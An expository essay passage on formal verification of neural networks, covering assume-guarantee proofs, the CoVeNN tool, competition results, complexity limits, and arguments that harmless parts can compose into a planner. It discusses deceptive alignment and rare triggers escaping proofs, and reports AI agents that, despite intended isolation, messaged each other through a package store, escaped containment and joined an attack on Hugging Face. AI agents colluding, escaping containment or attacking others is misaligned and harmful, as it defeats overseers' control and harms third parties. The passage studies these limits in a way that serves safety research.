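The verifier can now split the problem into cases. If $x$ is positive or zero, then $h_2 = 0$ and $y = x$, which is at most 1. If $x$ is negative, then $h_1 = 0$ and $y = -x$, which is also at most 1. Together the two cases prove the specification. If the limit were 0.9, the first case would produce a counterexample such as $x = 0.95$. A verifier that runs out of time or memory before it has settled every case returns "unknown".

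Every neuron that the verifier splits on can double the number of cases. One standard set of test networks, which advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, has only 300 neurons per network, but splitting on all of them could give $2^{300}$ cases. Good verifiers therefore try to compute tighter bounds first. Instead of a fixed range, they can bound each neuron by a straight line that depends on the input. For $x$ between −1 and 1, $h_1$ is never above $(x+1)/2$ and $h_2$ is never above $(1-x)/2$. Adding the lines gives

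$$y \le \frac{x+1}{2} + \frac{1-x}{2} = 1,$$

which proves the specification without any splitting.

The field's annual competition suggests that this approach works best in practice. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that α,β-CROWN won again. It passes linear bounds through the network on a graphics card and tightens them by gradient ascent. It splits cases where the bounds are still too loose, and uses each split to tighten them further.

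### The assume-guarantee rule

Long before anyone verified neural networks, computer scientists had a method for proving things about systems too large to analyse in one go. Duong, Shriver and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, credit it to a 1985 paper by Stark and apply it to networks. They write $\langle A, N, G \rangle$ for the claim that whenever an input satisfies the assumption $A$, the output of network $N$ satisfies the guarantee $G$. The rule for two parts is

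$$\frac{\langle A, N_1, I \rangle \qquad \langle I, N_2, G \rangle}{\langle A, N_2 \circ N_1, G \rangle}$$

The claim below the line follows from the two above it. $N_2 \circ N_1$ is the network that runs $N_1$ and passes its output to $N_2$. $I$, which I will call the interface, is a condition on that output.

To see why the rule is sound, take any input $x$ that satisfies $A$. The first claim says that $N_1(x)$ satisfies $I$. The second claim covers everything that satisfies $I$, so it covers $N_1(x)$, and $N_2(N_1(x))$ satisfies $G$. For $K$ parts, let $\gamma_0$ be the assumption about the input, $\gamma_K$ the guarantee about the final output, and $\gamma_1, \dots, \gamma_{K-1}$ the interfaces in between. Repeating the same step gives

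$$\left( \bigwedge_{k=1}^{K} \langle \gamma_{k-1}, N_k, \gamma_k \rangle \right) \Longrightarrow \langle \gamma_0, \; N_K \circ \cdots \circ N_1, \; \gamma_K \rangle.$$

The left side says that all $K$ local claims hold. If even one of them fails, the argument says nothing about the whole network.

Verifying parts separately can greatly reduce the number of cases to check. Suppose a verifier has to consider both states of each of 40 neurons. Analysing them together could mean about 1.1 trillion cases, whereas analysing two separate groups of 20 would mean about 2.1 million.

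If the overall claim is true, a suitable interface always exists, because $I$ can be the exact set of outputs that $N_1$ produces from the permitted inputs. But this set may have an extremely complicated shape, so tools tend to use a simpler set that contains it. This is often a box, which gives each number its own range and ignores any relation between the numbers.

The two-neuron network shows how a box can lose information that a proof needs. If the network is cut after the neurons, the second part only adds $h_1$ and $h_2$. At least one of these numbers is always zero, but the smallest box containing every possible pair also contains (1, 1). From that box, a verifier can prove only that $y$ is at most 2. No box is enough to prove the limit of 1.5, although the limit is true and a verifier that checks both parts together proves it easily. Adding $h_1 + h_2 \le 1$ to the interface would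 be enough. The proof therefore depends on choosing an interface that keeps the facts needed to verify the next part, and in a large network nobody knows in advance which facts those are.

### How CoVeNN looks for an interface

Duong and colleagues automated this search in a tool called CoVeNN. It cuts a network into consecutive parts and calls an existing verifier on each. It gives priority to cuts between layers, at points where few numbers cross, and as late in the network as possible. It also makes each part as large as the verifier can handle, so there are fewer interfaces to find.

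*Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* explains the procedure with a small hypothetical network. The inputs are $x_1$, between −2 and 2, and $x_2$, between −1 and 1. The specification is that the output $y_1$ is always larger than $y_2$. The verifier has run out of memory on the whole network, so CoVeNN cuts it in two. Two numbers, $a$ and $b$, pass from the first part to the second.

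For the first part, the verifier initially proves that $a$ lies between −5 and 5 and $b$ between −10 and 10. These bounds are too loose for it to prove $y_1 > y_2$ when it checks the second part. CoVeNN then searches for permitted inputs that make $a$ and $b$ as small or as large as possible, and finds values from −2 to 2 for $a$ and from −4 to 4 for $b$. The true ranges must be at least this wide, but the search may have missed more extreme values, so CoVeNN estimates ranges between the proved bounds and the search results, using −3 to 3 for $a$ and −5 to 5 for $b$.

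The verifier cannot prove this guess, but its failed attempt does prove looser limits. In trying to prove $a \ge -3$, it proves that $a$ is never more than 1 below −3, so $a \ge -4$. Similarly, the failed attempt to prove $b \le 5$ gives a proof of $b \le 7$. Relaxing the other two limits in the same way gives an interface of −4 to 4 for $a$ and −7 to 7 for $b$. The new interface is proved for the first part and is tight enough for the second part to guarantee $y_1 > y_2$, which completes the proof for the whole network.

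If the underlying verifier is sound, a bad guess wastes time but cannot make the final result unsound, because CoVeNN passes on only bounds that the verifier has proved.

### What CoVeNN achieved

Duong and colleagues tested CoVeNN on seven image networks with 20 specifications each. Four were ResNets, which are image classifiers with connections that skip over some layers. The other three were variational autoencoders, which compress an image and then reconstruct it. Every specification concerned small changes to one particular image. The results were:

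| Tool | Specifications verified, out of 140 |
|---|---|
| CoVeNN, using the verifier NeuralSAT | 95 |
| CoVeNN, using α,β-CROWN | 59 |
| CoVeNN with NeuralSAT, without refining the interfaces | 45 |
| NeuralSAT alone | 14 |
| α,β-CROWN alone | 11 |

The first figure is nearly seven times the result for NeuralSAT alone. The largest network had 110 layers and about 706,000 parameters. CoVeNN cut it into three parts and verified 13 of its 20 specifications, while neither verifier alone could handle any of them.

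The comparison somewhat favours CoVeNN, because Duong and colleagues deliberately chose networks that existing tools could not handle. Without CoVeNN, the verifiers failed mostly because they filled the graphics card's 24 gigabytes of memory. On the smallest ResNet, which did fit in memory, NeuralSAT verified 11 of the 20 specifications with or without CoVeNN. Decomposition let the verifier attempt larger networks, but there is little sign that it made hard proofs easier where memory was not a problem.

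Refining the interfaces doubled the number of verified specifications from 9 to 18 on one ResNet but made no difference on the largest. Tightening more numbers in each round helped only up to a point. The tool verified 83 specifications when it tightened 64 numbers per round and 95 when it tightened 128, but with 256 it spent so long on refinement that the total fell to 91 or 92.

CoVeNN can return "verified" or "unknown", but never a counterexample, because the first part may never produce the values inside the interface for which the second part fails. Duong and colleagues plan to use such failures to decide which ranges to tighten. No tool in the study found an answer for 42 of the 140 specifications.

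The parts in these experiments were also very large. CoVeNN used at most three per network, and each could contain dozens of layers. This division is much coarser than proving a lemma about every neuron or attention head and then combining thousands of them. The lemmas generally can't be reused either. A range proved for small changes to one photograph need not hold for another, so each new set of inputs may need a new chain of proofs.

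### How large the verified networks are

The largest network in the 2026 competition was an image classifier with 138 million parameters, the same size as the largest in 2025. The two networks in the vision transformer benchmark still had at most 76,000 parameters each, although a benchmark for image generators included larger transformers. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (about 94%), but the organisers and contributors had chosen problems that tools had some chance of solving within minutes.

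The two small vision transformers show how much this choice matters. Their designers used fewer layers and attention heads and replaced one standard operation with another that is easier to analyse. The networks classify about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. The specification allows each colour value to change by at most one step out of 255. In another benchmark, the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre.

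The competition's benchmark for language is smaller still. A large language model converts each sentence into a list of numbers, and a separate network with two layers and about 4,000 parameters sorts those lists into two classes, for example to detect when a user is asking if they are talking to a robot. Only the small network is verified. The proofs cover a box around the numbers for a sentence and some of its paraphrases. They do not show that every paraphrase falls inside the box, because that depends on the large model.

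For comparison, GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 2020, more than 1,200 times as many as the largest network in the competition and over two million times as many as either network in the vision transformer benchmark. Some openly available models have since passed a trillion. Parameter counts are only a rough guide to difficulty, since a huge network can be easier to verify on a tiny set of inputs than a small network on a large set. But frontier language models are far larger than the competition networks and also accept far more varied inputs.

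Attention heads in transformers use a function called softmax to turn scores into weights that add up to 1, and verifiers have to bound the result when they know only a range for each score. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) proves that the worst case occurs when each score is at the top or bottom of its range. With 100 scores there are $2^{100}$ such combinations, but after sorting, a verifier needs to check only about as many as there are scores. The paper also proves that no sound method can give a tighter bound from the score ranges alone. A tighter bound would require information about how the scores vary together, which is what the box lost in the two-neuron example. The tests used attention models for small standard image sets.

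The most ambitious attempt on a language model used GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) checks whether tiny changes to the numbers that represent a text can change the predicted next word. Its method multiplies an estimated error by a safety factor. A factor of 1.5 let some false claims through. With a factor of 2, random sampling and deliberate attacks found no contradictions, but the success rate at one size of perturbation fell from 54% to 40%. These results are useful evidence about GPT-2, but they are not a proof in the sense that the assume-guarantee rule requires, because the bound depends on a factor that was checked by sampling.

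The tools can also be wrong. In the 2026 competition, the organisers recorded 94 results from NeuralSAT and one from α,β-CROWN as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. The counts do not distinguish false proofs from other errors. CoVeNN achieved its best score with NeuralSAT, but with a different version from the one in the competition. Still, a proof built from many lemmas is reliable only if the tool checks each lemma correctly. Ladner and colleagues want future competitions to require tools to output their proofs, which would let a simpler program check them.

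The network that a verifier analyses also differs from the one that runs. Many verifiers reason about exact real numbers, while computers round every result, and different hardware may round differently. The 2026 organisers wrote a rule for proposed counterexamples that fall short of violating a specification by at most 0.0001, because rounding alone can decide whether they count.

### Why verification is hard in the worst case

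In 2017 Katz and colleagues proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Roughly, this means that checking a proposed counterexample is quick, but an efficient method that finds one whenever it exists would also solve a large family of problems that computer scientists believe have no efficient solution. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, cites this proof among several results that limit the prospects for certifying alignment.

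A benchmark in the 2026 competition shows where the difficulty comes from. It turns logic puzzles into networks. A puzzle has variables that can be true or false, written as 1 or 0, and a list of conditions such as "$p$ is true, or $q$ is false, or $r$ is true". A single neuron can test this condition, because

$$\max(0, \; q - p - r)$$

equals 1 if the condition fails and 0 if it holds. Two more neurons can force a variable between 0 and 1 to take one of those two values, because $\max(0, p) - \max(0, 2p - 1)$ is zero only at the ends of the range. An input that makes all these tests come out at zero is a solution to the puzzle. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether such an input exists would solve every puzzle of this kind quickly.

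Cutting a network into parts does not avoid the difficulty of verifying it. If every true specification had a chain of short interfaces whose links anyone could check quickly, the chain for a network that encodes an unsolvable puzzle would be a short proof that the puzzle has no solution. Most computer scientists doubt that such short proofs always exist. If they are right, some networks have true properties but no such chain of interfaces.

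The results are worse for transformers that take inputs of any length. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, study a simplified transformer in which each attention head attends to exactly one earlier or later position. They prove that deciding whether such a transformer accepts at least one input is EXPSPACE-complete, and that under standard assumptions no algorithm can do it in less than doubly exponential time. This could represent a safety question if "accepting" meant producing a forbidden output.

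The proof uses attention to make the transformer count. In a small example from Bergsträßer and colleagues, the transformer accepts only a text that lists the binary numbers from 0000 to 1111 in order, with a letter and a separator after each. At each separator, an attention head looks back to the previous separator and checks that the number has gone up by one. The shortest accepted text has 16 blocks of six symbols, or 96 symbols. Each extra digit roughly doubles this length, although the transformer grows only slightly. By arranging such lists in rows and comparing each row with the one before, they build transformers whose shortest accepted text is doubly exponentially long. Such a transformer would reject every text a tester could type, but the claim that it rejects everything would still be false.

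Real language models have a limited context length, which rules out those enormous inputs but still leaves far too many to try one by one. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens (words or pieces of words), so there are about $10^{47}$ possible sequences of only ten tokens. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024) proves that a similar question is undecidable for one class of transformers whose position codes grow without limit.

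These results all concern the worst case, as Großmann acknowledges. A network trained on ordinary data may be much easier to verify than one that encodes a logic puzzle or a giant counter. Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest looking for classes of transformers that cannot encode large counters, since these might be easier to verify. They also describe transformers as largely out of reach of current verification tools, and *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) says that researchers have addressed transformers only sparingly. Training can also make verification easier, but one 2026 benchmark suggests a limit. Its six image classifiers had all been trained for provable robustness, yet α,β-CROWN failed to settle about 5% of 60,000 problems within 1,000 seconds each.

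### What an interface has to state

The assume-guarantee rule treats an interface as a single condition, $I$, which must cover every number that passes from the first part to the second. ResNets and transformers have connections that skip layers, so a condition on only a layer's main output would leave the numbers carried by those connections unconstrained. A single attention head is also an awkward component, because later layers receive its output added to the outputs of other heads and to the values carried by skip connections. A proven bound on one head restricts the sum only if there are bounds on all the other terms.

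Another way to decompose a classifier is to replace it with several smaller networks, each responsible for some of the labels. Together they only approximate the original, so the proof must include a statement of how closely they agree with it. Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, argue that test accuracy is a poor measure of this, because two classifiers can have the same accuracy and still disagree about borderline cases. They require the disagreement between the decomposed network and the original to stay below a chosen level near the original's decision boundary, where a tiny change to the input can change the label. The parts must also be smaller than the original and sufficiently different from one another.

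In their experiments, language transformers largely met this requirement, while image models often did not. Smaller networks are easier to analyse, and Lee and colleagues report that they help with verification. But proofs about the smaller networks do not automatically apply to the original. Lee and colleagues allow a small amount of disagreement between the two, which they estimate by searching inputs near the boundary. Even if the smaller networks provably never produce a forbidden label, the original might still do so on the few inputs where they differ. If the original responds to a rare trigger, the search could easily miss it. CoVeNN avoids this problem because its parts, run in order, are exactly the original network.

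The interface may also connect a network to something that is not a network. Imagine a network that adjusts the water level in a tank once a minute. The level $l$ should stay between 2 and 8 metres. The network receives a reading $r$ from a sensor that is accurate to within 0.1 metres, and changes the level by $f(r)$. Rain and leaks can change it by up to 0.5 metres more. A verifier would have to prove that

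$$2.5 \le l + f(r) \le 7.5 \quad \text{whenever} \quad 2 \le l \le 8 \;\text{ and }\; |r - l| \le 0.1.$$

Someone analysing the tank itself can then show that the next level will be between 2 and 8 despite rain and leaks. If the level starts in this range, it is still there after one minute, after two, and so on for as long as the tank operates. A finite proof about the network has given a guarantee with no time limit, because each step ends with the level in the range that the next step assumes.

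Each number in the formula is part of the interface. If the verification assumed a perfect sensor, its result would not cover the real tank. If the network took a percentage as input instead of metres, the two halves of the proof would be about different functions. A network with memory would also need a condition on what the memory can contain, and a proof that the condition still holds after every step. For an AI agent, this is the important requirement, because its notes and earlier outputs affect what it does later.

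Competition benchmarks already include small problems of this kind. In one set of control tasks, two to six numbers describe each system, and the verifier must prove that from every safe state in a bounded region, the system remains safe after the next step. The designers merged the controller, the model of the physical system and the safety condition into one network so that existing tools could handle the tasks. A new version of the competition's specification language lets a single specification refer to several networks, which should make some of this merging unnecessary.

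### Ruling out a harm without ruling out an optimiser

Suppose a chain of proofs shows that, for every input in a set $A$, a network's output stays outside some forbidden region. Then no inner optimiser in the network can produce a forbidden output on those inputs, whatever its mesa-objective. This holds even if one of the parts searches for a plan that harms people. The network's weights are fixed, so each input gives a definite output, and the proof covers the output for every input in $A$. If the system makes random choices, as language models often do when they select words, the proof has to treat the random numbers as part of the input.

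Deceptive alignment does not invalidate such a proof. The verifier uses the weights to establish the result for every input in $A$, including any that the model would classify as coming after the tests, and it does not need a definition of an optimiser to do so.

For the same reason, the proof gives no information about whether the network contains an optimiser. On the 16-square grid, every statement of the form $\langle A, N, G \rangle$ holds for both the lookup table and the search program or for neither. Splitting the search program into parts would not change this, because each lemma would state what a part outputs and would still hold if a table with the same outputs replaced that part.

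The proof also doesn't cover inputs outside $A$, which is currently the more serious limitation in practice. Most of the sets in the competition are small neighbourhoods around particular images. If a model misbehaves only when its input contains a certain phrase or date, small changes to ordinary inputs will probably never include that trigger. The control tasks do cover every state in their region, but those states have at most six dimensions. A useful guarantee for a language model would have to cover any text that might trigger the behaviour, and someone would first have to define exactly which outputs count as harmful.

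## Why harmless parts can make an optimiser

Under the assume-guarantee rule, a verifier proves a different property of each part of a network, depending on what the next part needs. It would be simpler to prove the same property of every part, such as that it doesn't plan. However, John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that a network may be able to plan even if none of its parts can.

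### Transistors that plan nothing

Wentworth writes that he knows how a transistor works and how to wire transistors into a processor and memory. He can write a compiler for that processor, and he can program and train a neural network from scratch. So he understands all the low-level pieces of a neural network and how they connect, but he still doesn't really understand what goes on inside a trained one. He concludes that interpretability is not composable, meaning that someone can connect pieces they understand, in a way they understand, and get a system they don't understand.

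Wentworth argues that being a mere tool is not composable either, so a system made entirely of tools may not be a mere tool itself. A transistor does not model people, protect itself or optimise anything. But if an AI that pursues goals is possible, engineers can build one from transistors. He states this conditionally, but chess programs and route planners, which run on transistors, already search for plans.

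Supervising each piece would not help much. Wentworth says he could watch a single logic gate while a program runs and make sure it did nothing suspicious, but that watching every gate this way would do almost nothing to stop a malicious program. A gate that outputs 1 when both its inputs are 1 works the same way whether the program is sorting photographs or stealing passwords.

Wentworth objects to any plan that divides a large problem into very small pieces, though he acknowledges that nobody proposes to make AI safe by inspecting transistors. One such plan would be to hire ten thousand researchers to interpret one small circuit each. Proving a separate lemma about every attention head would be similar. The more pieces there are, the more the result depends on how they combine, which Wentworth regards as the central problem.

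The argument is a counterexample. It shows that we can't infer that a system doesn't plan just because its parts don't, but it doesn't show that facts about the parts are useless. A pocket calculator and a chess computer may contain identical transistors, connected differently. An exact description of every transistor and connection is enough to work out what either machine does, although Wentworth's own example shows that working this out can fall far short of understanding the machine.

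### A route planner made of twelve units

A network small enough to check by hand shows the same thing. Suppose a driver can take any of four routes, none longer than 10 minutes. The network receives how many minutes each road will take. Its first step adds up the minutes for each route and subtracts the total from 10, so faster routes score higher. Today the routes take 7, 3, 5 and 8 minutes, which gives scores of 3, 7, 5 and 2.

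The network now has to find the best score. Myrisiotis (2026), in *A Hand-Checkable Proof That Two Hidden ReLU Layers Compute the Maximum*, gives the standard way to find the larger of two numbers with a ReLU:

$$\max(a, b) = b + \text{ReLU}(a - b).$$

If $a$ is larger, the ReLU outputs the difference, and adding it to $b$ gives $a$. Otherwise the ReLU outputs zero and the answer is $b$. Four scores need a small knockout tournament:

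$$\max(3, 7) = 7 + 0 = 7, \qquad \max(5, 2) = 2 + 3 = 5, \qquad \max(7, 5) = 5 + 2 = 7.$$

The driver needs to know which route won, so the network must carry each route's number along with its score. The forum post *Inner Optimization Mechanisms in Neural Nets* suggests encoding such extra information in the numbers themselves. If the network multiplies each score by 10 and adds the route's number, the four entries become 31, 72, 53 and 24. A second tournament on these entries returns 72. Subtracting ten times the winning score leaves 72 − 70 = 2, so the network outputs route 2.

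Each match takes two ReLU units, one to compute $\text{ReLU}(a-b)$ and one to pass $b$ to the next layer. Two tournaments of three matches each therefore take twelve units, in two layers. The method works when the scores are whole numbers, and if two routes tie, the higher-numbered route wins. With fractional scores it can fail near a tie, because the right answer jumps from one route to another while the output of a ReLU network changes continuously.

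If a traffic jam adds five minutes to route 2, its score falls to 2. The entries are then 31, 22, 53 and 24, and the network outputs route 3 without any change to its weights. It has a set of options and an objective, and it returns the option that scores best. It only chooses from a fixed list, much as an image classifier chooses a label, so someone could reasonably object to calling it an optimiser. But researchers have built more elaborate optimisers from the same units. *Provably Good Solutions to the Knapsack Problem via Neural Networks* (2020) describes ReLU networks that choose valuable items to pack within a weight limit. They imitate dynamic programming, which builds the answer from answers to smaller versions of the problem. *ReLU Neural Networks of Polynomial Size for Exact Maximum Flow Computation* (2021) similarly describes networks that compute the largest amount that can flow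 through a system of pipes.

Suppose a verifier inspects the twelve units one at a time for signs of search. One of them computes $\text{ReLU}(a-b)$. In an image network, an identical unit might help to detect edges by responding when one pixel is brighter than its neighbour. A check of the unit alone must give the same result in both networks, so if the edge detector passes, the route planner does too. A check that rejects both because they compare two numbers would also reject almost every network in use, since every ReLU compares a weighted sum with zero.

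A check on all twelve units together could recognise the tournament, so larger components help. But a larger planner could be spread over several components of that size, and its design might be unfamiliar. Myrisiotis describes a network that finds the largest of six numbers with two hidden layers, of 17 and 41 units. A knockout tournament would need three hidden layers. The network's first layer compares pairs of numbers. In the second layer, 33 of the units each compare the sum of two of the resulting maxima with the sum of two others. The last step adds and subtracts the results so that everything except the largest number cancels out. Myrisiotis found this arrangement by computer search, and someone looking for a knockout tournament would probably not recognise it. He also cites computer-assisted proofs that two hidden layers are enough for up to twelve numbers. *How Many Neurons Does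 it Take to Approximate the Maximum?* (2023) cites a result that one hidden layer is not enough for three numbers.

Combining proofs about the parts would work on the route planner. A verifier could prove that each match returns the larger of its two inputs, then use the assume-guarantee rule to prove that the whole network returns the fastest route. These lemmas specify what each part does, so together they show that the network is a planner. The lemma "this unit does not search" is also true of every part, but it omits what the part computes, which the verifier needs to work out what the whole network does.

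### Which properties carry over

A property is closed under composition if a whole has it whenever all its parts do. Some useful properties of network components are closed under composition, but those that would directly rule out a mesa-optimiser are not.

If every layer of a network only multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds the results, the whole network is linear too, and it cannot pick a maximum, however many layers it has. Suppose a linear network $f$ always returned the larger of two numbers. Then $f(1,0) = 1$ and $f(0,1) = 1$, so linearity would require $f(1,1) = 2$, but the larger of 1 and 1 is 1. Letting each layer add a constant doesn't help, because $f(0,0)$ must equal 0, which forces the constants to cancel.

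But even a linear network can do some kinds of optimisation. Suppose each layer receives an estimate $x$ and a target $t$, passes on $t$ unchanged, and replaces $x$ with

$$0.9x + 0.1t.$$

This is one step of gradient descent on $(x-t)^2$ with a step size of 0.05. Fifty layers shrink the distance between the estimate and the target to about 0.5% of its original size. Hubinger and colleagues count gradient descent as an optimiser, so whether this network counts too depends on what it means to represent an objective explicitly. The proof from linearity rules out choosing the best of several options, but it doesn't rule out every kind of optimiser. It also applies to hardly any networks that people use, because nearly all of them contain ReLUs or other nonlinear functions.

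Bounds on sensitivity also carry over, but they get weaker. A function has a Lipschitz bound of $L$ if its output never changes by more than $L$ times the change in its input. When layers run in sequence, their bounds multiply. Fifty layers with a bound of 1.1 each could amplify a change by a factor of

$$1.1^{50} \approx 117.$$

If colour values run from 0 to 1, altering each by one step out of 255 could then move the output by up to 0.46. The network may be much less sensitive than this, because an input that triggers the worst case in one layer need not do so in the others, but bounding each layer separately cannot show this. Even a tight bound wouldn't rule out a planner, because finding the maximum of several inputs has a Lipschitz bound of only 1 if the size of a change means the largest change to any single input.

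A whole network can also have a property that its parts lack. For example, a network can compute the larger of two numbers as $b + \text{ReLU}(a-b)$. This output never falls when either number rises, but the unit $\text{ReLU}(a-b)$ can fall when $b$ rises. A verifier who rejected the network because of that unit would make the opposite mistake. One commenter on Wentworth's argument argued more generally that the parts may not need the property at all, and that how they combine is almost the whole problem.

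Parts that do not plan can form a network that does, as the twelve units show, and parts that have no goal can form a network that has one. In the route planner, the preference for short journeys comes entirely from the first step, which subtracts the minutes from 10. If that step passed on the minutes themselves, the same tournament would choose the slowest route, which today is route 4. A verifier inspecting only the first step would find some addition and subtraction, and one inspecting only the tournament would find a way of choosing the largest number, with nothing about journeys in it. Neither would find the network's goal, because it comes from the connection between the two.

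Similar failures are well known in computer security. *Detecting speculative leaks with compositional semantics* (2026) is about processors that guess what a program will do next and start work early, which can expose secrets. Its method can analyse different kinds of guess separately or together. A program that is insecure under one kind alone is also insecure under the combination. But some programs are secure under each kind alone and insecure when a processor combines them, so separate analyses can miss leaks.

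*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) makes the point about AI agents with tools. Spera represents what the agents can do as a set of capabilities, with rules for obtaining new ones. In the paper's travel example, an agent can book a flight only once it has both a suitable price and the result of a visa check. Suppose a forbidden capability requires two others, and two agents have one each. Neither agent can reach it alone, but together they can. For instance, one agent might be able to read private records but have no way to send them anywhere, while the other could send emails but not read the records.

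Spera says that this is not a new mathematical observation and that security researchers have studied it for decades. The paper examines 900 records of AI systems using several tools, and finds that 42.6% contain steps that depend on more than one earlier capability. That suggests the structure is common, but not that these combinations were dangerous. Spera, who works at a company and has filed a provisional patent on the method, also claims that validating components individually and then combining them gives no formal guarantee of safety, however carefully the components are designed. This is too strong if validation includes suitable interface conditions. *End-to-end Compositional Verification of Program Safety through Verified and Verifying Compilation* (2025) proves that program modules remain safe when joined if they meet stated conditions at their boundaries. The proof does not depend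 on how the inside of each module was verified, so engineers can combine results from different methods.

Another remedy is Spera's own algorithm, which pools all the agents' capabilities and repeatedly applies the rules to find everything the agents can reach together. It is fast, even for large sets of rules, but it works only if somebody has written down every relevant rule. Nobody has a list of which features in a trained neural network combine to produce a plan.

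### Can good interfaces solve the problem?

Wentworth's critics mostly accepted his logic. One replied that people who hope to divide up hard problems believe only that they can choose to combine pieces in a way that stays understandable, not that understandable pieces always form an understandable system. The critic cited chip factories with billions of components, the Linux kernel with tens of millions of lines of code, and military operations that can involve millions of soldiers. The critic agreed that combining the pieces is the central problem but called it engineering rather than research, because people already know how to do it in other fields. The critic worried instead that equally powerful systems that nobody understands might be much easier to build.

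Another commenter doubted that people understand those examples well enough. People know roughly how a factory or an army works, but that may not support the solid guarantees that a dangerous AI system would need. Large programs can run reliably enough for ordinary use and still contain bugs that nobody has found.

According to a more detailed reply, the whole is more likely to behave as its parts suggest when there are fewer components and fewer unexpected ways for them to affect one another. With good enough interfaces, one could connect a large number of components without creating something that secretly plots against people. Wentworth called this a good description of the issue but disagreed about how easily people can find such interfaces, especially for proposals in which many people or AI systems each answer a small part of a question and pass on their answers in ordinary language.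 He thought that language loses a lot of information. Although people seldom disagree about what a tree is, a client often fails to explain to a seller what they want.

In *Interfaces as a Scarce Resource*, Wentworth argues that good interfaces are scarce. He accepts that production lines and competitive markets divide some problems very well, but claims that people find it hard to discover new ways to divide a problem, and that anyone who could do this reliably could make a great deal of money. A safety plan that repeatedly divides every problem into smaller parts needs a good division each time, and a single part that resists division could spoil the result. It can also be hard for non-experts to tell who has answered a specialised question well.

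Wentworth allows that an organisation of well-intentioned agents might itself be well-intentioned if each agent could predict how its actions would affect the whole organisation. He does not expect this of agents that see only a small part of the problem. Suppose each person in a large hierarchy receives two reports and passes on the more compelling one. After 20 levels, the person at the top receives the most compelling of about a million reports, although nobody compared more than two. If the most compelling reports aren't the most accurate, the hierarchy has optimised for something none of its members wanted. The tournament in the route planner has the same structure.

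A critic objected that economists usually explain the failures of organisations by conflicts of interest, which would disappear if everyone shared a goal. Wentworth answered that he had worked in startups of about 20 people who mostly shared a goal and still had plenty of trouble coordinating. His experience is fairly weak evidence about large organisations. His point about selection is stronger because it does not depend on intentions, which the components of a neural network lack.

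Linux and chip factories show that people can understand large systems when the designers choose the interfaces and keep to them. Nothing in gradient descent requires such interfaces. It adjusts all the weights together to improve a score, and unless developers restrict the connections, later layers can use anything that earlier layers compute. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, recommend that developers design any system containing an AI agent so that they can prove it safe before deployment, rather than build it first and look for a proof afterwards. Research may still find good interfaces inside trained networks, but calling the verification of these networks an engineering task assumes that such interfaces exist.

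One commenter suggested choosing different components, using a safety engineering method called STPA. It treats a system as a set of controllers, each acting on a process and receiving feedback from it, which draws attention to the loops through which parts affect one another. The commenter hoped that researchers might one day translate a trained network into a diagram of such controllers and verify the translation, but nobody in the discussion showed how to do it.

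### Search across repeated calls

A network can also take part in a search without containing one. Developers often call a network many times and give it memory, software tools, or space to write down its reasoning. *Inner Optimization Mechanisms in Neural Nets* gives the examples of a language model that writes out several plans and compares them, and image generators that improve a picture over many passes.

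The distance program on the 16-square grid can get around the moved wall if it can update its stored distances. The original program always moves to the neighbour with the lowest stored distance. It got stuck when the wall moved to between c1 and d1, because c1 was still stored as one step from the goal. The updating version makes one change before it leaves a square, replacing that square's distance with one more than the lowest distance among the squares it can reach from there. At c1, both reachable neighbours have a stored distance of 2, so the distance for c1 changes from 1 to 3. If the program then moves up to c2, it no longer returns to c1. It moves across to d2, which has a stored distance of 1, and then down to the goal.

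Each call still compares at most four neighbouring squares. A proof that a single call looks only one step ahead would still hold, but over many calls the program finds its way around a wall that was not on its original map. The search happens in the loop connecting the program to its notes and the grid.

The parts of such a loop can be even simpler. For example, a counter can run from 0000 to 9999 and enter each number into a lock that opens for one four-digit code. The counter has no information about the lock, and the lock only tests the codes it receives, but together they will find the right code within 10,000 attempts. Kang and Kim prove more generally that if one program can check any proposed answer and another eventually proposes every possible answer, a loop that runs both will find an answer whenever one exists. Replacing the counter with a well-trained network changes the order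 of the proposals, so the loop may find the answer much sooner.

A tool can even do all of the searching. A network that copies a chess position into a chess program and copies back the move does not search, but the combined system does. A verifier who wants to rule out planning therefore has to analyse the whole loop, tools included. Limiting the number of layers in the network would not limit this kind of search, because the loop can always run again.

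A component's surroundings may also differ from what a proof assumes. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on computer-security tasks and intended to keep them isolated from one another. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for the evaluation organisation METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a shared store of software packages, which was not designed to keep its users apart. Together, the agents achieved things that none could have achieved alone, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A proof that assumed an agent would receive no messages from the others would not have applied to these agents.

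Kang and Kim make a similar point about the environment that was supposed to contain the agents. OpenAI had tested it assuming that the package store only supplied packages, but the agents could also make the store send requests to other servers. A proof that the environment was safe under that description would have been valid, and the agents would still have escaped. Even with a valid proof, people have to trust the program that checked it, the mathematical theory behind it, the formal definition of harm, and the match between the model and the real system. Many proofs can share the same checker and theory, but the match with reality has to be checked again for every deployed system. For a system made of many components, that means looking for every way one component can affect another, including ways its designers never intended.

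## What learned planners look like inside trained networks

Somebody chose the weights of the twelve-unit route planner so that it would plan, but training can also produce planners. Researchers have analysed one in unusual detail, a small network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. In *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues call it a "concrete example of a mesa-optimizer". Its parts are simple enough that one can work out what a verifier would have learned by checking each part separately.

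### A puzzle game and the network that plays it

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a grid onto marked squares called targets. The player can push only one box at a time and can never pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one careless move can make a level unsolvable. The game is PSPACE-complete, so an efficient method for solving every level is unlikely to exist.

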